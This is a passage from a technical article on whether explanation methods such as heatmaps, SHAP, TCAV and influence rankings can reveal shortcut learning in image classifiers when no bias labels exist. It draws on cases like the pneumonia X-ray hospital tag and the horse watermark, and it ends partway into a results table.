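# Using explanation methods to detect learned shortcuts without labelled bias data

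## Shortcuts, missing bias labels and the kinds of explanation

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on a model's training distribution but uses a feature the task's designers did not intend, and that may fail elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows can do well on cows in fields but miss one on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects this case and many like it. Other researchers use the terms spurious correlations, confounders, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the faces of the people asking. Explanation methods are techniques for showing what a model's prediction depended on, such as particular pixels, words or training examples. Developers use them to look for shortcuts, and often have few other ways to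 find them when nobody has recorded which inputs contain the suspicious feature.

A much-cited case comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on images pooled from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. On new images from the same two institutions, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random pneumonia image higher than a random image without pneumonia, so guessing gives 0.5.) On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815. Ranking patients only by their hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the NIH and Mount Sinai test images.

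To test whether the difference between hospitals was responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai (a rate of 9.9%, against 0.1% at the other hospital), the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Knowing a patient's hospital helped predict pneumonia only in the second cohort.

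A network could identify the hospital from the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, because the tokens often differed from site to site. When Zech and colleagues trained a second network just to name the hospital, it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images, and on some of them its heatmap was brightest at the token. Geirhos and colleagues describe the pneumonia model as using the token, which goes further than the experiment showed. Their simpler version is useful for defining terms, so suppose that a pneumonia classifier does respond to a hospital tag in the corner. The shortcut is the rule that leads from tag to diagnosis. The intended feature is whatever domain experts accept as a proper basis for the prediction, here the signs of infection in the lung. A bias label records whether an image carries the tag, or which hospital it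 came from.

The task, not the dataset, determines which features count as intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of bird photographs with a lake in the background. The lake is irrelevant to someone telling waterbirds from landbirds by anatomy, but it is the relevant feature for someone sorting the same birds by habitat, in which case the bird is the distraction. Some unwanted correlations exist in the world (waterbirds live near water), while others come from how people collected the data, as with the two hospitals.

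Good performance at new sites also doesn't prove that a model uses the intended feature. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that a network might detect the tube instead of the collapse. Because this treatment is common, such a model could perform well at other hospitals and still fail in an emergency department, where the patient has no tube yet.

### Why test accuracy does not expose a shared shortcut

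Developers normally split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so if the tag goes along with pneumonia in one, it does so in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by location. As long as the test images come from the same distribution, test results cannot show which of the three it uses. The small network they trained had learned to use location, and its performance fell to chance when location no longer matched the category.

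The shared correlation need not be perfect. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays, 475 show pneumonia and carry the tag, 475 show healthy lungs and have no tag, 25 show pneumonia without the tag, and 25 show healthy lungs with it. A classifier that responds only to the tag gets the last two groups entirely wrong but the other 950 images right, for an accuracy of 95%. A classifier that responds only to the lungs and errs on one image in twenty has the same accuracy.

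Held-out accuracy can even rank two models in the wrong order. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, then trained it again after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. The original version was more accurate than the retrained one on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%).

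### What it means that the bias cannot be quantified

With bias labels, the invented X-rays give up their secret at once. A developer sorts the images into four groups (pneumonia or not, tag or not) and computes the accuracy in each. The lowest of the four is the worst-group accuracy. In symbols, if $y$ is the true label, $a$ the unintended attribute and $\hat{y}$ the prediction, it is

$$\min_{(a,y)} P(\hat{y} = y \mid a, y).$$

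The tag-based classifier scores 0% here and the lung-based one about 95%. Real gaps can also be large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographed birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On celebrity faces, with hair colour as the target and gender as the unintended attribute, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

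Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody thought to define. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside average accuracy, but also changes the make-up of the minority group between training and test. One rival method that had been slightly ahead on the original data then dropped by about 34.7%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that validation sets often contain too few exceptions to the shortcut to be a reliable basis for choosing between models. If every sick patient in the test data carries the tag and no healthy patient does, two of the four groups are empty, and accuracy on them cannot be measured even with perfect labels.

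A developer who has no bias labels but already suspects the tag can run an intervention test, which changes the suspected feature, holds the rest of the input fixed and records how much the output changes. Here that means erasing the tag from some X-rays and pasting it onto others. The test measures reliance, the degree to which the model's output changes when a feature is added, removed or altered. Reliance differs from worst-group accuracy because a model may respond slightly to the tag without changing its diagnosis. The test also requires an artifact that somebody can edit cleanly, which is easy for a metal token and much harder for the grey tones of a particular scanner.

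Without bias labels or a named artifact, there are no groups to compare and nothing to erase. Saying that the bias cannot be quantified means only this. Taking the minimum score over every possible grouping is useless, because any model that makes at least one error scores zero on a group containing only that error.

External data can still reveal a problem, as the Indiana images did. But the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 combines the effects of every difference between the hospitals, so it does not identify the tag, or any other feature, as the cause. Zech and colleagues point out that all the Indiana images came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's came from portable scans of inpatients, and that their labelling procedure counted pneumonia more liberally at Mount Sinai.

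### The families of explanation

Most explanation methods need only the model and some inputs, which makes them attractive when bias labels are missing. They differ a good deal in what they return.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its importance to a prediction, and for images the scores usually appear as a heatmap. The simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a reference input, often a black image, to the real one. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides random patches of an image or random words of a text, records the model's output each time and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the scores. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and scores a feature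 by its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the coarse feature maps in a late layer of an image network, which produces a blurry heatmap. With any of these methods, a user would hope to see the tag highlighted in the pneumonia classifier's heatmap.

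A bright spot in an attribution map gives a location but does not show whether the metal, the letter stamped on it or the shade around it made the difference. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on image models, gives this as a possible reason why attribution methods helped real users identify biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

One response is to score concepts, and TCAV is the best-known method for doing so. The user collects images that show a concept, such as X-rays with a token, and images that do not. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, then computes how often a small step in that direction raises the score for pneumonia. The user has to think of the token first, and collecting the examples amounts to writing a few bias labels by hand. Fel's method CRAFT extracts its concepts automatically.

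Another family of methods ranks training examples by influence, meaning how much the prediction would have changed had each example been missing from training. If the top-ranked examples for a healthy NIH patient are NIH images with the same token but quite different lungs, the reader has grounds to suspect a shortcut. Counterfactual methods change an input as little as possible to flip the model's decision, and the reader compares the result with the original. If changing only the corner of an X-ray flipped the diagnosis, that would be close to an intervention test, without anyone having to design one in advance.

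A developer can also build a model that people can read in full without a separate explanation, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a linear model with a few weights. By contrast, the network of Zech and colleagues had 6,963,081 parameters. But readable models do not suit every kind of data. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a linear model with five to ten features is inadequate for text.

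### The husky and the horse

Two early demonstrations did much to popularise the practice. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

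They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled one husky on snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. Ten of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might use. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten images, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

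That is a large shift, though the study was an easy test. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow without any help, and everyone saw the images a second time with the explanations, so some might have noticed the snow just by looking again. The study also didn't include a reliable classifier, so we can't tell how often the same students would have lost trust in a model that deserved it.

LIME has to hide patches of an image, and Sokol and Flach (2020) later pointed out in *LIMEtree* that filling a patch with its average colour barely hides it if the colour was already uniform, as with snow. They tested this on a standard image network, not on the wolf classifier. With all but one patch of a husky photograph filled this way, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77%, down from 83%. When they used solid black, "Eskimo dog" was no longer among its top two answers. For the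 wolf classifier, this casts more doubt on the heatmap than on the conclusion that it relied on snow, because Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced the snow themselves and seen the classifier's predictions follow it.

Nobody planted the shortcut in the second case. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two image classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image regions. The deep network scored much higher overall, with a mean average precision (a standard score for such benchmarks) of 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%, so both appeared able to recognise horses.

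The LRP heatmaps looked nothing alike. For the deep network the relevance lay on the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier almost all of it lay in the bottom left corner, where a closer look at the photograph turned up a small copyright tag, a photographer's watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, gave the fuller account that made the case famous. The tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and in a benchmark of 9,963 images it had gone unnoticed. (They also describe a way of clustering heatmaps that separates out the tagged horses semi-automatically.)

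They also tested both classifiers on edited pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". So the tag was informative in the benchmark, because it tended to appear with horses, but only the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. Later researchers have questioned what the heatmap showed by itself, but the evidence from the edited pictures does not depend on how that question is answered.

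The horse tag was a small mark in a predictable place, so anyone who saw that corner highlighted knew what to remove. The hospital signal in the X-rays was spread across the image. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, for NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They concluded that the network did not need the token. A developer who saw the token highlighted and cropped it out would have removed the one cue a person can see, but the network could still have used other regions to tell the hospitals apart.

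## What an attribution score measures, and what it does not

If a heatmap is brightest at the hospital tag, a developer may conclude that the classifier's output depends on the tag and that the tag is correlated with pneumonia in the data. Either can be true without the other. For example, the horse tag was informative in the benchmark, but the deep network hardly relied on it.

Conversely, a model can rely on a feature that has no statistical association with the target, because the feature helps it cancel noise in another one. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) separates influence on the model from association with the target by defining two sets of features. The first contains every feature that influences the model's output, which for a linear model means every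 feature with a non-zero weight. The second contains every feature that depends statistically on the target, and one can estimate it from the data without a model. Suppressors belong only to the first set.

Both sets contain the shortcuts and the intended features that a model has learned. Only someone who knows the task can tell the shortcuts from the intended features, whichever formula produced the scores.

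### The formulas and the questions they answer

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, for example its score for pneumonia, and $x_j$ for one feature of that input. The gradient score of the feature is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one feature with everything else held fixed, so it can mislead anyone interested in larger changes. Suppose a model's output is three times the brightness of a tag in the image, capped at 1. When the tag's brightness is 1, the output is already at its cap and the gradient is zero, yet erasing the tag would lower the output from 1 to 0.

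Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by covering the whole path from the reference input, or baseline, $x'$ to $x$:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients credits feature $j$ with part of the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ as all the features move together in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For the capped tag, with a baseline brightness of 0, the score is 1, as one would want. But the score depends on the baseline. The factor in front of the integral is zero whenever a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black letter on the token scores exactly zero, however much the model relies on it.

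SHAP's average over orderings is called the Shapley value. With $d$ features in all, the value for feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The attribution score depends on $v(S)$, the value of knowing only the features in the set $S$. A model needs a complete input, so computing $v(S)$ requires a choice about how to handle the missing features. The marginal (or interventional) version fills them in with values from other examples, ignoring any correlation with the known features. The conditional (or observational) version averages the output over examples that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

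To see how far apart they can be, take a model that outputs its first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, and data in which a second feature is always an exact copy of the first. Let both have a mean of zero. The marginal Shapley values are $x_1$ and 0. The conditional ones are $x_1/2$ and $x_1/2$, because learning the copy is as good as learning the original. So the conditional version gives half the credit to a column that the model never reads. The paper that introduced SHAP, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), defined it with the conditional version but computed the marginal one, which is much cheaper, and the most common software still does the same. (Later variants add assumptions about which features cause which.)

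Attribution methods give different scores even on a linear model. Suppose a model adds 3 points to its output when the tag is present, and 20% of the reference images have the tag. The gradient for the tag is 3 on every image. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline that has no tag, gives 3 to images with the tag and 0 to the rest. The marginal Shapley value is 2.4 with the tag and −0.6 without it, because it compares each image with the reference average. For a feature with weight $w_j$, the three scores are $w_j$, $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$ and $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $x'_j$ is the baseline value. None of these formulas uses the diagnosis labels, so a feature's association with the diagnosis can affect the scores only through what the model learned in training.

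### A suppressor with as much weight as the signal

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out what popular methods do in about the smallest case that contains a suppressor. There are two equally common classes, $z = 1$ and $z = -1$, and two features:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The first feature is signal plus noise. The second is only noise, and nobody could use it by itself to do better than a coin toss. But the two noise terms have a correlation $c$, so $x_2$ gives some idea of how much noise is in $x_1$. If their standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear guess at $\eta_1$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. The best classifier subtracts this guess from $x_1$ and looks at the sign of what is left, so its weights satisfy

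$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, which gives unit-length weights of 0.70 and −0.71. The classifier therefore puts slightly more weight on $x_2$, which has no information about the class, than on $x_1$, which has all of it. With noisier signals, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. The weight on $x_2$ is still useful, because it raises accuracy from about 87% with $x_1$ alone to about 97%.

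Now take the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, whose marginal Shapley values are 1.41 and −0.71. The high $x_2$ indicates that $x_1$ probably came out about one unit too high. A reader would naturally take the negative score to mean that a high $x_2$ is evidence against class 1, but $x_2 = 1$ is equally likely in both classes. Wilming and colleagues (2021) give a medical version. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model would subtract the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who saw "sex" near the top of the explanation might then wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

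The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score, as do counterfactual explanations and permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy). A few methods give it exactly zero. The simplest of them, called Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the suppressor this is

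$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = w_1\,c\,s_1 s_2 + w_2\,s_2^2 = 0,$$

because the weight on $x_2$ is exactly the one that removes its trace from the output.

Wilming and colleagues observe that the methods that give $x_2$ a score of zero all use the correlations in the training data. The gradient depends only on the model, so it cannot use them. In a second dataset, the two features could be independent and a high $x_2$ could really be evidence against class 1. Training on that dataset could produce the same weights, 0.70 and −0.71, and therefore the same gradient, even though $x_2$ would be informative there and is a suppressor in the first dataset.

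### Should a suppressor get a score?

One reply is that the model does use $x_2$, so an explanation of the model should show it. Changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output, which is what reliance means. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Marginal values were the better guide for changing a model's prediction. Conditional values recovered more of the true genes when the aim was to discover which genes mattered in a biological dataset and the model was sparse, keeping only a few of many correlated features.

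The reply is correct about reliance, but a developer could still mistake $x_2$ for a shortcut and remove it, which would lower the accuracy in the example from 97% to 87%. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that a watermark on a photograph can have the same role if a model uses it to clean up the pixels underneath. Keeping a suppressor is also risky. If the two noise terms were no longer correlated at a new site, accuracy with the same weights would be only about 81%, which is worse than using $x_1$ alone. So the developer has good reason to know about $x_2$, but the score doesn't show what sort of dependence the model has on it.

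Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means for a model to use a feature. Suppose non-native speakers score ten points lower on a timed test than native speakers of the same ability, and a hiring model adds the ten points back. Editing only the language field in an applicant's record changes the model's output by ten points. But if a non-native speaker had grown up speaking the language, their test score would have been ten points higher and the model would have added nothing, so the output would have been the same. Editing the record therefore shows that the model relies on the language field, even though being a native speaker has no overall effect on an applicant's output.

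Haufe and colleagues therefore want attribution methods to have what they call the statistical association property, meaning that a method gives a feature a significantly non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They consider this property necessary, though not sufficient, for diagnosing faulty models, for scientific discovery and for deciding where to intervene. The usual faithfulness checks don't establish it, because they test whether performance drops when a feature is deleted, and deleting a suppressor also makes performance drop.

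More broadly, they complain that researchers tend to invent an algorithm first and look for a use afterwards. They would start with what a particular person needs to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it with proofs and synthetic data with known answers. For example, a developer who wants to discard unused inputs needs the suppressor on the list, while a physician worried about confounding needs to know what role it plays.

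The association property also has drawbacks. Suppose two features are independent coin tosses, and the target is 1 when they differ. Each feature alone is independent of the target, so a method with the property must give both of them zero, although together they determine the target. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion looks at one feature at a time, and leave interactions to future work. A method that follows the data can also highlight features the model barely uses. In the horse benchmark, the deep network gave high scores to horses, and about a fifth of the horses had the tag. The tag would therefore covary with the network's output, and Pattern would highlight it, even though removing the tag hardly affected the network.

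In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) try to combine the two approaches. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then converts that model's weights as Pattern does. On a benchmark with known answers, it gave fewer false positives than the other methods they tried.

### The impossibility theorems

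Suppressors mislead people about the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some of the most popular scores can mislead them just as badly about the model. In the paper's setup, a user sees the scores for one input and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near that input. For example, the user might have to decide whether the output changes or stays the same when the corner of the X-ray gets somewhat lighter or darker.

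Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include, for any behaviour near the input, models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement. Some of the baseline data must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

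In a made-up example with one feature, let $u$ be the brightness of the corner, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let the baseline images be spread evenly over that scale. Completeness then requires the score to be $f(u)$ minus the average output. Model A outputs $u$. On an image with $u = 0$, its output and its average are both 0, so the score is 0, although any change in brightness would change the output by the same amount. Model B outputs 0 when $u$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and $-8(|u| - 0.5)$ outside that range. Its average output is −1, so its score on the same image is 1, although changes in brightness of up to 0.5 would not affect the output. A developer relying on these scores would wrongly suspect model B instead of model A.

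Both scores are calculated correctly. Model B's output at $u = 0$ is one point above its average. But that score compares the output with the baseline, and the developer wanted to know how the output changes near the input.

The general proof uses the same freedom. Keep a model fixed near the input and tilt it further away, until the average on the baseline data produces whatever score one likes. For any two local behaviours, the class then contains a model with each behaviour and the same score $\phi$ for both. Whatever rule the user follows, it must lead to the answer "the model responds" with the same probability, $h(\phi)$, in both cases. Call the worst-case chance of catching a model that responds the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of clearing a model that doesn't the specificity. The sensitivity is at most $h(\phi)$ and the specificity at most $1 - h(\phi)$, so

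$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, so without further assumptions about the model, the user cannot count on doing better than random guessing.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes, but erasing a tag is not a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave out the conditional version of SHAP. They expect a similar result for it but do not prove one.

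### Worst cases and typical models

A single counterexample breaks a worst-case guarantee, but Model B would be an unusual result of training. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence on how often real models behave like Model B. The first uses a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope of the curve at $x = 1$ in between 25% and 50% of cases.

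They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For each network they took 20 test examples, varied single features by up to a tenth of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

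This is evidence about trained networks, but it doesn't settle much about whether heatmaps can reveal reliance on hospital tags. The image features were single pixels, and the changes to them were small. A tag covers many pixels, and a developer wants to know what happens when the whole tag is removed. A heatmap could rank single pixels badly and still highlight the corner where the tag is.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a reader must know about a model for its explanations to be informative. Their results are for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves open. (This differs from the informativeness of a feature.) If the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, gradients are uninformative, because tiny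 ripples in the function can give the slope at a point any value while hardly changing the predictions. Gradients become informative if the reader also knows that the slope is limited and cannot change too quickly. Likewise, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth.

The reply that real models are better behaved than the worst case can succeed only if someone specifies how well behaved they are, which is hard for a large network. Even then, an informative explanation may rule out very little.

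Günther and colleagues also prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Their criterion counts only what the explanations exclude with certainty, so the results do not make it pointless to look through hundreds of heatmaps. A developer who sees the same bright corner on 200 X-rays is judging what is likely, based on what training tends to produce, and Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. They accept explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, but object to using them where people need a guarantee.

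*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features are near copies, equally good models can rely on either one, so a faithful ranking may change from one training run to the next. An auditor can still examine a single trained model, but the findings may not apply after the model is retrained.

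### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model often enough to answer it. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, choose $n$ random values for it within the range of interest, run the model on each, and see whether the output moves. Suppose the range has width $\delta$, the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit, and a change of $\varepsilon$ is large enough to matter. Their version of this test never accuses a model that ignores the feature, and it catches a model that responds with probability

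$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together. A ten-pixel watermark would need an estimated 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%.

Somebody also has to choose the ten pixels, so the test can't be used on a tag that nobody has noticed. A developer who has noticed the tag can erase all of it with one extra run per image, and has little reason to infer its effect from a heatmap.

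Even a perfect intervention test measures only whether the model relies on a feature, so it would flag the suppressor $x_2$ along with any shortcut. To learn whether the tag is informative, the developer has to count how often it appears with and without pneumonia, which requires bias labels for at least a sample of the images. If the output responds to the tag but the tag is equally common among sick and healthy patients, the model is probably using it to correct another feature or in combination with one, and cropping it out could make the diagnoses worse.

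## Known and unknown shortcuts: the central experiments

A developer who erases a hospital tag and reruns the model must already suspect that the model relies on the tag. Explanation methods are appealing largely because they might alert developers to shortcuts they do not yet suspect. A shortcut is unknown if the person reading the explanation has not heard of it and does not suspect it, even if someone else knows about it, such as the experimenters who planted it.

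Confirming a known shortcut is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Suppose a network estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and predicts "pre-puberty" whenever the image has a hospital tag in the corner. A developer who suspects this can select images with the tag, request an explanation of the pre-puberty score, and check whether it highlights the tag. Without that suspicion, the developer has no reason to do any of this and might look at random images instead. If 2% of the images have the tag and the developer looks at 50, there is a 36% chance that none has it and a 37% chance that exactly one does. A single heatmap with a bright corner is easy to dismiss as noise.

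TCAV and influence rankings also depend on the user already suspecting the shortcut, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. To find the tag using an influence ranking, the user has to start from an image that has it and then notice that the top-ranked training images have it too.

Explanation methods do sometimes reveal unknown shortcuts. For example, nobody had noticed the copyright tag on the horse pictures until researchers looked at heatmaps. But one success doesn't show how often these methods succeed, since researchers rarely write papers about heatmaps in which they noticed nothing. To estimate the success rate, experimenters need models whose shortcuts they already know and participants who interpret the explanations without being told what those shortcuts are.

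### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

Two years earlier, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had tested heatmaps and their readers separately. To test the heatmaps, they put every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

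They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. SSIM measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. The scores ran from 0.78 to 0.98 when they first adjusted the ideal map to reflect how each method treated the background alone. Without that adjustment, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, had the highest score with the adjustment. The result therefore depends a good deal on which ideal map is used, although most methods did put weight on the background.

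For the second part, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model had been trained on ten breeds, each shown with its own background. Beagles were always in a canyon, for example, and Chihuahuas always against a blue sky. The test pictures kept these pairings, so the predicted breeds would have given little sign of whether the model relied on the backgrounds.

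With both gradient heatmaps and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for a model that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, both medians were 3, and the mean was slightly higher for the background model (3.05 against 2.81). For each method, most participants said that the background model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

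Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the participants were unsure. They compare this with a model trained on random labels, which participants rejected with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that the breeds were wrong. Their conclusion is fair, but a drop from 4 to 2 for two of the three methods is also quite a large effect. It is hard to know how much of the drop the heatmaps caused, because every participant saw one. The 2022 study added a group who saw only the predictions.

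### Planting the tag, the stripes and the blur

The 2022 study used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, from infancy to post-puberty (12,282 training images), grading arthritis in knee X-rays on a five-point scale, and naming dog breeds. For each task, Adebayo and colleagues planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class, which was pre-puberty in the bone-age task. The signals were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background.

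Planting a signal in the data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it, so they checked. Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $x^+$ the same image with the signal added, $\hat{y}$ the model's predicted class, and $j$ the class that had the signal in training. Their spurious score is

$$P\big(\hat{y}(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big).$$

This is an intervention test on many images at once. If the model had put 100 X-rays in other age groups, and adding the tag moved 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score would be 0.9. A model counted as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

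The study excluded models that scored between the two cut-offs. A network that uses the tag only when the bones are ambiguous might score 0.3, and its explanations would presumably be harder to interpret than those of a network that uses the tag almost every time. The study therefore tests explanation methods on a fairly easy version of the problem.

With both kinds of model available, Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures. The known-signal measure compares the shortcut model's explanations of tagged images with an ideal explanation that highlights only the tag. A high value is good, and the measure applies when the user already knows which images to look at.

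The cause-for-concern measure compares the explanations of the shortcut model and the normal model on images without the tag. This imitates a developer who has never come across the tag. A high value is bad because it means the two explanations look the same, so nothing in them could give the developer reason to worry.

The false-alarm measure again uses images with the tag, and measures how closely the normal model's explanation resembles the shortcut model's. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal tag-only explanation instead. High values are bad here too, because they mean the method highlights the tag even when the model ignores it.

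### What the heatmaps showed

For heatmaps, all three measures are SSIM scores. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. These are the averages for bone age:

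| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
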